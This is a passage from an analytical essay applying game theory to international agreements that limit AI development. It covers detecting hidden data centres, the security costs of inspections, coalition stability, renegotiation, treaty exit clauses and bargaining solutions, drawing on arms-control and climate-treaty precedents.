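All these calculations assume that inspectors have some chance of finding a secret project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how that chance changes as dangerous AI requires fewer chips. It defines a policy's enforcement breaking point as the amount of computing power below which the policy stops working.

They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. The first two should remain feasible as the amount falls, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort, and only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Finding hidden chips fails first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

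| Size, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip | Power use | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection starts to fail below roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide the site. They base this mainly on one test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but concealment would make their work harder too. If a state tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected.

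Some proposed rules apply far below this level. A treaty that researchers drafted in 2025 to prevent premature superintelligence would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Such a rule can work for chips that states declare or inspectors track from the factory, but inspectors could not expect to find an undeclared group that small from the outside.

Sales records can help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, or 5% of the total. Plan A's figure of 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips today, so Plan A assumes that two cooperating governments could trace considerably more than public records allow.

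If states track all new chips, they need to find hidden ones only when the agreement begins. However, a hidden stock that is harmless at first may become dangerous as algorithms improve, even if it never grows. This is a second way for an agreement to decay. In Gan's terms, each finding would require more resources just as the states needed findings sooner.

Plan A includes measures to slow the improvement of algorithms, but one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that limits on data centres would be enough. The commenter wanted restrictions on publishing research, with Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, and asked what would keep the agreement stable if each could use the algorithm secretly. Monitoring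 would no longer deter either government, and each would hold back only if it was too afraid of the technology to use it, even as its only user.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In Gan's game, the only drawback of more monitoring is that it uses resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that monitoring reveals. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

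In this model, one state could arm and another monitors it. An agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter secret arming but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though one would save both states the cost of an arms race.

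Coe and Vaynman prove that without this conflict, the states could always reach an agreement, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. The state that might arm could allow enough access to show that it was complying.

Their historical cases support the argument. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it believed that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These cases show that the problem is common, but not how severe it would be for AI.

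Coe and Vaynman's criteria suggest that the intrusiveness and risk of monitoring would vary with the activity and the site. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when a forbidden activity is small or resembles a civilian one, and training a forbidden model can look much like training a permitted one. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Allowing access is less risky at a commercial site that holds few state secrets than at a military one.

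Gan recognises that the game leaves out this security cost. One could include it by raising the cost of monitoring. If each inspection cost a state as much in exposed secrets as in resources, the total cost would double, and cooperation would be impossible from the start. This would still be incomplete, because the inspecting state would also gain an advantage in any later race or attack, and Gan holds the payoffs from racing fixed.

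The two models make nearly opposite assumptions about the cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. In Gan's example, monitoring costs 97% of what each state gains from cooperating by month 18. If Coe and Vaynman are right about budgets, the cost of monitoring would overtake those gains much later than month 18.9, and states would more likely limit monitoring because of the secrets it exposed.

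Openness could also shorten the time left to respond. Plan A would make research transparent so that each side could check the other's work, but published methods may help a follower catch up. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and faster diffusion would shorten it. Gan doesn't connect diffusion to the level of monitoring.

Aarne and Petrie think secure chips could ease the conflict by proving that a computation followed the rules without revealing everything else about it. However, they expect inspectors would still have to check the chips for tampering, and a rival could learn from those visits where the data centres are and how to attack them.

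## Renegotiation, coalitions and hold-out states

Monitoring protects an agreement only if the other members act on what it finds, and they may all prefer to leave a violation unpunished. Two members may also decide to cheat together. The Nash test rules out neither possibility, because it covers only deviations by one state acting alone.

### When two members cheat together

Suppose three states have agreed to show restraint, and each has some hidden chips. No state has enough for a decisive project, so a state that acts alone in diverting its chips gets a payoff of 5 instead of the 6 it gets by complying. If two states pool their chips, each gets 7 and the third gets 2. Universal restraint is a Nash equilibrium, but any two members would gain by breaking it together.

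In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players of any size can change its choices together so that every member does better. The prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium. Mutual restraint fails the test because either state gains by racing alone, and mutual racing fails because both states gain by switching to restraint together.

This requirement is too strict, as Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*. If two states in a prisoner's dilemma jointly stopped racing, each would immediately have a reason to start again, so their joint move would not last. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, therefore counted only self-enforcing joint moves, which are those that no smaller group within the coalition would go on to break with a self-enforcing move of its own. An equilibrium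 that survives all such moves is coalition-proof.

Mutual racing is coalition-proof in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, where both states would stick to restraint if they switched to it together. This assumes that the states can coordinate the switch just by talking, which Aumann later doubted.

In the example with hidden chips, the treaty fails the coalition-proof test if each cheat would keep its bargain with the other. If either could get 8 by withholding its results from its partner, their bargain would fail too. Distrust between potential cheats therefore helps protect the treaty. In this respect, close allies that already share research are a greater danger to an agreement than two rivals.

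Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In Moreno and Wooders' example, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, player 3 pays players 1 and 2 a penny each. Otherwise, player 3 collects a penny from each of them. Players 1 and 2 can both gain by jointly deviating from any Nash equilibrium of this game. A stable agreement exists only if those two can base their choices on a shared coin toss that player 3 can't see.

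### Forgiving a cheat

Under grim trigger, cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to permanent racing, which gives each state 5 a year instead of 6. Both would therefore do better to drop the punishment and return to restraint. A state that expects this will cheat, because it gets 7 for one year and then returns to 6 a year.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, considered it inconsistent to assume that players can agree to cooperate at the start but can't agree to resume after someone cheats. They called an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if no single player would want to back out of a threat when the time comes to carry it out, and if the agreement never leads the players into a future that is worse for all of them than another future it also provides for. Grim trigger fails the second condition because it provides for both permanent restraint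 and permanent racing, and racing is worse for everyone. Pareto comparisons, used so far to judge outcomes, therefore also help to determine whether a threat is credible.

Even an agreement to race for ever passes the weak version, because it provides for only one future and so contains no better one to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's strong version also requires that, at every point, no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement be better for everyone. In some games, no agreement passes the strong version.

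Two states can solve the problem with a punishment that benefits the victim. After one state cheats, it restrains for a year while the victim races, and then both return to restraint. The victim gets 7 instead of 6 that year, so it has no reason to forgive. The cheater gained 1 by cheating and loses 3 during the punishment. If it refused and kept racing, it would get 5 instead of 3 this year but face the same punishment next year. Accepting is better if the cheater's discount factor is at least two-thirds, compared with the one-half required for grim trigger.

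In a two-state agreement, the victim punishes a cheat by racing while the cheat restrains. The victim then gains exactly what the cheat hoped to gain, so punishing is worthwhile whenever there is a temptation to cheat. For AI, however, accepting the punishment might mean closing data centres while a rival pulls ahead, and a state would refuse if one year could decide the race.

Renegotiation also limits how unequal an agreement can be. Farrell and Maskin worked out which profit-sharing deals two colluding firms could sustain. Each firm must get more than a ninth of the joint profit if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and almost a third if they compete on price. A firm that gets very little is hard to punish without also hurting the other firm.

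In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly more demanding. Eric van Damme separately proved the result for the prisoner's dilemma. Other game theorists have defined renegotiation-proofness differently, and some of their definitions allow more cooperation.

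### Why only a few states may join

Farrell and Maskin were not convinced that their definitions suit games with more than two players, where smaller groups could also renegotiate. The economist Scott Barrett nevertheless extended the idea to treaties among many states in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997). He required a treaty to be individually rational, meaning that no state gains by acting alone, and collectively rational, meaning that the states never all prefer to replace its terms or call off its punishments.

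Suppose that restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 3.5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *n* states restrain, each of them gets *n* − 3.5 and each racing state gets *n*. Racing is dominant, because a state that restrains loses 3.5 and gains only 1. But if five states all restrain, each gets 1.5, compared with 0 if they all race.

In Barrett's simpler model, each state first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then choose together whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders choose separately. Barrett assumes that members always comply, to see whether getting states to join would still be a problem.

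Three members would each lose 0.5 by restraining, so they race. Four members would each gain 0.5, so they restrain. A coalition is stable if it passes two tests:

- **Internal stability:** no member gains by leaving. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5.
- **External stability:** no outsider gains by joining. A fifth state gets 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining.

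A coalition of five fails the internal test because a member that left would get 4 instead of 1.5, since the other four would carry on without it. The stable size in this model is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. The number of states in the world affects how much the coalition achieves, but not its stable size.

| States in total | Stable coalition | Total gain achieved | Total gain possible | Share achieved |
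|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 66 | 330 | 20% |
| 100 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 | 4% |

Outsiders do best: when four of the five states join, the one that stays out gets 4 and each member gets 0.5. The choice between racing and restraint is a prisoner's dilemma here, but the choice between joining and staying out is a game of Chicken, in which each state would like to stay out while the others join.

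The five states might try to prevent this with a clause that brings the treaty into force only if all five ratify it. But if one refused, the other four could still gain 0.5 each by going ahead, so they would rewrite the clause. With four states, a clause requiring all four to ratify is credible, because if one refused, the other three would have no reason to go ahead.

Barrett's repeated model, in which members can cheat after joining, gives the same limit. The punishment is the penance described above, in which the cheat restrains while every victim races and gets 1. With four states, forgiving the cheat would give each victim only 0.5, so they punish. With five, it would give each victim 1.5, so they forgive, and the threat fails. The threat would still fail if only some victims punished, because those still restraining would do better with everyone back in the agreement.

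Barrett concludes that states' reluctance to join limits cooperation more than their reluctance to comply. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left. A treaty that can deter a state from leaving can therefore deter it from cheating too.

He also finds that large coalitions form mainly when there is little to gain. If restraint cost 99.5, all 100 states would join, because if any one left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the rest. But each would gain only 0.5, for a total of 50. When restraint costs 3.5, a coalition of four states produces a far larger total gain, though it leaves 96% of the possible gain unrealised.

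The result also holds when countries can choose how much to cut, rather than only whether to cut. In a worked example that Barrett prepared for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, ten countries decide how much pollution to cut, and only three sign the treaty. It raises the ten countries' total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

Many real treaties have far more members than this. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) trace the pessimistic prediction of small coalitions to an optimistic assumption, that members care about each other's welfare as much as their own. When members give less weight to one another, larger coalitions form. The same idea can be applied to Barrett's payoffs in the linear example. If each member counts the others'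 benefits at half their value, six members would be indifferent about restraining and seven would restrain, so the stable size is seven. In the paper's own model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Barrett compares two environmental treaties in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries. The United States stayed out, developing countries joined without having to cut anything, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target.

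Under the Montreal Protocol, members could not trade banned ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This threat to non-members was credible because the trade ban would also stop production from moving to those countries, which gave members their own reason to enforce it. Members never had to carry out the threat.

Under Kyoto, a country that emitted 100 tonnes over its limit had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next limit, so it could insist on a generous one and cancel the penalty. Members could also bar a cheat from trading emission permits. But if the cheat was a large seller, barring it would raise the price for every country that needed to buy permits, and those countries would have a reason to forgive it, just as the victims do in a group of five.

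Barrett contrasts this with the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002, which broke World Trade Organization rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, and President Bush withdrew the American tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Trade rules are easier to enforce than climate agreements because an injured party can retaliate against the offender alone, whereas other countries cannot withhold a stable climate from Canada alone.

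The comparison does not isolate the effect of treaty design. Protecting the ozone layer was so cheap relative to its benefits that, by Barrett's account, every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other did. In game theory terms, a ban was already the dominant strategy for these countries. Bringing in poorer countries was harder, and the treaty did so partly by paying their costs. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund for these payments.

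A trade ban can make full membership stable in the linear example. Suppose there are 100 states and an outsider loses 0.1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. A state then gains by joining once more than 25 others are members. A coalition of four is also stable, however, so the states still need a way to reach the critical number.

The closest equivalent for AI would be to refuse advanced chips to states outside the agreement. Sellers would lose revenue, which weakens the threat. But they might want such a ban for its own sake, as with Montreal, since their chips could end up in projects the agreement was meant to prevent.

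### What good compliance shows

States keep most of their treaties, and treaties rarely contain penalties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, leading members of the managerial school, concluded that penalties matter little. They attributed most breaches to vague terms, governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, or economic and social changes that nobody controls. Their remedies are clearer rules, technical help, better ways of settling disputes and more openness.

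Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) object in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign. They give the analogy of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more of them in schools that have cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Interpreting a compliance record therefore requires knowing the treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

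In a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The managerial school replies that retaliation is costly, often hurts states that complied, and can set off a long cycle of reprisals over what may have been a technical breach. It also argues that openness can deter cheating without formal penalties, because a state expects to gain less from cheating if it thinks others will find out. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that states would keep a demanding treaty without penalties. Barrett adds that a credible threat rarely has to be used, so the rarity of sanctions does little to show whether treaties need them.

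Barrett also thinks joining and complying are separate but related problems that should be analysed together. The Chayeses consider only compliance, while Downs and colleagues treat the two as one problem. Even if the Chayeses are right that states honour what they sign, deep cooperation could still fail because too few states sign.

The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is very shallow by this measure. Years of perfect compliance by both sides would be weak evidence that they would keep to a limit on AI development. The dialogue would still be useful practice in settling misunderstandings, which the managerial school would recommend.

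### How many states an AI agreement needs

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, so an agreement can start close to the two-player case, in which renegotiation does the least damage. The number of capable states will grow if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. In the linear example, renegotiation starts to cause problems when that number goes from four to five, but nobody knows the equivalent number for AI.

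The linear example also assumes that each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety. In RAND's model, a single racing state brings the full shared harm on everyone. If that is right, a coalition that leaves out one capable state adds no safety, rather than 80% of the possible gain.

However, an open hold-out would then be easier to deter. Once one state races, the others gain no safety by holding back, so they race too and have no reason to reconsider. With the two-state payoffs, the hold-out gets 5, when it could have had 6 by joining. This deterrent works only if the others learn of the refusal before they commit. A state that joins and cheats in secret can still get 7.

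The danger from AI probably lies somewhere between the two assumptions. A small state with a careless project is dangerous, but less so if it is years behind. The members might then continue without it, which makes holding out attractive.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

Members can also pay a hold-out to join. In the five-state example, the fifth state loses 2.5 by joining, while each of the other four gains 1. The four could pay it 2.5 between them and still gain 1.5 in total. This is difficult to arrange because each of the four would rather be the state that gets paid.

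A further problem arises when the leader in a technology race pays a laggard to stay out. If the leader pays every year, the laggard falls further behind until it can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. If the leader pays everything in advance, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes that the leader share technology instead. The laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and receives other discoveries in return. These discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so each side still has a reason to comply. In their model, this kind of bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

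When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is too large, the laggard can't threaten the leader, so the leader has no need to share, and if it is too small, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up.

As noted earlier, sharing benefits can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a promise to share after reaching AGI raises the value of second place only if the laggard believes it. Once it has AGI, the leader may have nothing to fear from breaking that promise, so handing over technology during the race is more convincing.

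Sharing discoveries could also increase the risk to everyone by helping the laggard catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The leader would therefore have to choose discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but do little to advance the dangerous technology. With general-purpose AI, these may be hard to separate from discoveries that do advance it.

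The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 190 states belong to it, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. That help was evidently not enough for states that badly wanted the weapons.

### Exit clauses and expiry dates

A state may be more willing to join an agreement that it can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train an AI, signed by China and the members of NATO but not by some states with weaker AI programmes. A signatory that breached the cap would risk little beyond damage to its reputation.

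Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions within that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. The table compares these provisions with those of some existing treaties.

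| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | No state has left |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation; the treaty has expired |
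| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year | The United States has used the exit clause twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | No state has left |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 5 years, plus 2 | 4 months | – |

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members tied to a longer notice period might lose their lead before they could respond. The United States gave a similar reason for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue states" that the treaty did not bind. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier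 AI.

Leaving out an exit clause would make withdrawal legally harder, though it wouldn't physically stop a powerful state from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause unless all the parties consent or the treaty implies a right to leave. It can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions.

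An exit clause need not weaken the agreement much. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing only while its rival restrains. If it announces its exit and complies until the notice runs out, both states start racing at the same time and it gets 5 instead of 6. A secret breach is much more tempting. The notice has to be long enough for the others to restart their own programmes, but the threat from hold-outs is a reason to make it shorter. A state could also prepare quietly before giving notice by building up chips and staff that the agreement allows.

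Expiry dates are riskier. Finke expects that if AI developers are confident the agreement will lapse, they will spend its last months preparing to speed up. A known end date also weakens the threat of retaliation in earlier years. The option to extend helps only if members expect to use it. They would have to agree on an extension, so a state that wanted the cap to end could refuse.

A short term also weakens any penalty that carries over into the next term, because a member that cheated can refuse to join that term. This problem undermined Kyoto's penalty. Kyoto's targets covered only five years, while Montreal's cuts were permanent. If members of an AI agreement want a fixed term, they would do better to impose penalties within it.

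## Pareto optimality as a test of efficiency

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so mutual racing fails the Pareto test as long as mutual restraint is feasible. This conclusion doesn't depend on whose interests matter more.

The test settles little else, because outcomes in which only one state races also pass it. A treaty that permanently restrained one state while letting the other race would therefore be efficient. Replacing mutual racing with that treaty would move the states from an inefficient outcome to a Pareto-optimal one, but it would not be a Pareto improvement, because the restrained state's payoff would fall from 5 to 3.

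States can also take turns, which adds many more optimal outcomes. The full set of optimal outcomes is called the Pareto frontier. Suppose state 2 always restrains while state 1 races in some years. If state 1 races one year in three, it averages about 6.3, and state 2 averages 5, which is what state 2 would get if both raced. If state 1 races less often than that, both states do better than if both raced. The same holds with the roles reversed. All these deals are optimal, so the Pareto test gives no basis for choosing between them.

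### Power and the division of the gains

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that power usually determines which point on the Pareto frontier states choose. He studied international rules for radio, satellites and telecommunications, where governments mostly disagreed about that choice. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. Where power was more equal, as in allocating the radio spectrum, states agreed on rules, but new technologies shifted power and led states to dispute the rules again.

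An AI agreement would raise the same kind of dispute. A freeze on training at today's levels would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling would let China catch up. Both countries might prefer either arrangement to a race and still fail to agree on which to adopt.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the best-known formula for dividing the gains, which is separate from Nash equilibrium. The formula starts from the disagreement point, the payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂ that the two sides would get if talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), the product of the two sides' gains.

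Nash showed that only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies four conditions, which *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists. The outcome must be Pareto efficient. Two sides in identical positions must get the same payoff. The outcome must not change when a side's payoffs are measured on a different scale, or when options that the two sides would not have chosen are removed.

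If both states in the prisoner's dilemma would get 5 from failed talks, the solution is full restraint, with 6 each. Suppose instead that state 1 is ahead, so that a race would give it 6 and its rival 4. Full restraint would then give state 1 no gain, so the solution lets it race one year in three, for average payoffs of about 6.3 for state 1 and 5 for its rival. State 1 gets a larger share because it would do better if talks failed, but it receives that share as permission to do something dangerous.

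Transfers would allow a better deal. Suppose state 2 can give state 1 money, technology or trade concessions, and state 1 gains as much from each transfer as state 2 loses.

| Payoffs if talks fail | Bargain without payments | Bargain with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 6, 6: both always restrain | 6, 6: both always restrain |
| 6, 4 | 6.3, 5: state 1 races one year in three | 7, 5: both always restrain, and state 2 pays 1 |

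Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, prove a general version of this result in a model where two states bargain over a policy and a payment. If each knows the other's position and payments are unrestricted, they always choose the efficient policy, and the balance of power affects only who pays. They conclude that critics such as Krasner are wrong to think that power shapes the design of institutions when payments are possible. That is a fair correction about policy, but it won't do much to reassure a government that cares mainly about its share, since in the table state 1 still gets 7 and state 2 still gets 5.

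The result also has limits that matter for AI. If one state is about to become much stronger, it may be unable to pay its rival enough in advance to compensate for the change. A moderate shift in power causes no trouble, a larger one leads to an inefficient policy, and a very large one leads to war. When a state doesn't know how well its rival would do without a deal, allowing payments can even make agreement less likely.

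States can also change the disagreement point before they negotiate. If payments are possible, state 1 in the table raises its eventual payoff from 6 to 7 by racing ahead first. The prospect of talks can therefore encourage the racing that the talks are meant to stop. If bargaining power becomes unequal enough, the weaker side may gain little by negotiating. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses the extreme case for people bargaining with an AI. As all the bargaining power moves to the AI, the outcome approaches the deal the AI prefers among those that people would still accept.

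Different bargaining formulas can divide the same prize differently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two parties divide a prize and one of them is risk-averse, valuing its share at the share's square root. The Nash solution gives the risk-averse party a third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, gives it 38%. Both divisions are Pareto optimal, so pointing out that the result is efficient doesn't answer a state that objects to one of the formulas.

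### Why patient states may take longer to agree

Patience helps states enforce an agreement. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that patience can also make the agreement harder to reach. If the terms will last for decades, states have reason to hold out for better ones.

In his model, two states that prefer different deals first bargain over which one to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. Until one gives way, both go without the benefits of cooperation. In one example, winning the dispute is worth 20% more than conceding it, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. By the same formula, the average wait would be two years at a discount rate of 5%, and five years at 2%.

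Fearon uses this to reinterpret the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. In the early 1960s satellites made it possible to monitor missiles without inspectors on the ground. After that, the main obstacle to the first strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972, was deciding which weapons to count and what levels to set.

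The historical record could also mislead in the other direction. States have no reason to bargain seriously over terms they expect to be unenforceable, so studies of serious negotiations will tend to find that enforcement was not the main problem. According to Fearon, states in this position talk about how to make monitoring work, sign vague agreements or don't negotiate at all. The AI dialogue between the United States and China looks more like this than like hard bargaining over limits.

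Rapid AI progress weakens the threat of retaliation, as RAND's repeated model showed, but it could also speed up agreement, since Fearon finds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperating will be available only for a short time. The exception would be a deal with lasting consequences. If an agreement decided who would control superintelligence, each side might hold out even with very little time left. A fixed term of a few years, like the one Finke proposes, would lower the stakes of each negotiation but weaken enforcement near the end of the term.

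The prediction of delay is less secure than the rest of the argument because it assumes only two possible deals. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's positions, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know each other's positions, the models allow both quick agreement and long delay.

### Efficient compared with what?

An AI race looks inefficient compared with a world in which everyone shows restraint and nobody cheats. That comparison helps measure what is at stake, but it is a criticism of governments only if they could reach that world.

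In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the only self-enforcing outcome. If the states cannot change the game, they would not keep to any better arrangement. Racing is then constrained efficient, meaning that no arrangement within their practical limits would make one state better off without making the other worse off. Calling such a race wasteful implies that the states could get inspections, penalties or a longer relationship on acceptable terms.

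In Gan's model of a monitored pause, monitoring initially costs about a third of what mutual restraint is worth. This spending is wasteful only if someone can find a cheaper way to deter cheating. By month 24, monitoring costs so much that racing is better than a monitored pause.

Private information can also prevent an efficient agreement. Suppose a state would shut down a dangerous project for a price. Only that state knows what the project is worth to it, and only its rival knows how much the rival would pay. The state has a reason to exaggerate the project's value, and the rival has a reason to understate its interest. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller in this position make a deal whenever one is worthwhile and never when it isn't. The result assumes that either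 side can walk away, that no outsider subsidises the deal, and that the ranges of the two sides' possible values overlap.

In the main example, each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best possible procedure is for both to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. If the project is worth 0.5 to its owner and shutting it down is worth 0.6 to the rival, the owner asks for 0.58 and the rival offers 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have helped both.

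The two sides agree only if their values differ by at least 1/4, so 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable deals, so the loss is only about 16% of the possible gains. An outside party could make every worthwhile deal possible, but its subsidy would have to be as large as the average gain from trade.

The theorem is less discouraging when a deal is clearly worthwhile. If both sides know that the project is worth at most 0.4 to its owner and that the rival would pay at least 0.6 to stop it, a fixed price of 0.5 always works. Common knowledge that racing is very dangerous would help states in this way, and it would also make them more confident in each other. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) also shows that efficient trade can be possible if the value a trader places on the good depends on how rich the trader is. The original theorem assumes that it does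 not.

An agreement can also be efficient by one definition and wasteful by another, depending partly on when one judges it. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six definitions of efficiency. They differ in whether one judges an agreement before anyone has private information, once each party knows its own, or after all of it is revealed, and in whether one allows for the parties' incentives to lie. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone would vote to reject a rule that is efficient given those incentives, so they look for "durable" rules that can survive such a vote.

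States may therefore do better to settle terms before they know their own positions. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier procedures by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet achieve full efficiency without a subsidy, but that a party that already knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part. A party that signs before learning its value has no such reason to refuse. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how far such early commitment can overcome private information. This supports Wagman's proposal that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs for a slowdown, though both governments already know a good deal about their own programmes.

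### Gains that could pay for the losses

Many useful changes hurt someone, so they fail the Pareto test, which also provides no way to rank them. The Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, is easier to pass. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

Suppose one state races while the other restrains, and the racer then agrees to restrain as well. The racer's payoff falls from 7 to 6 and its rival's rises from 3 to 6. This is not a Pareto improvement, but it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the two payoffs are on a common scale, such as money, because the rival could pay the racer more than 1 and keep most of the gain. The Kaldor-Hicks test can therefore rank mutual restraint above lone racing, which the Pareto test can't do. Its need for a common scale is a weakness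 when the losses include security or prestige.

The Kaldor-Hicks test is also a poor guide to which treaties states will sign. In the earlier five-state example, the fifth state's joining would pass the test, but that state will stay out unless the others actually pay it. Governments do sometimes pay. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies had unfairly harmed Brazilian exporters. As Kennard and colleagues recount, the United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

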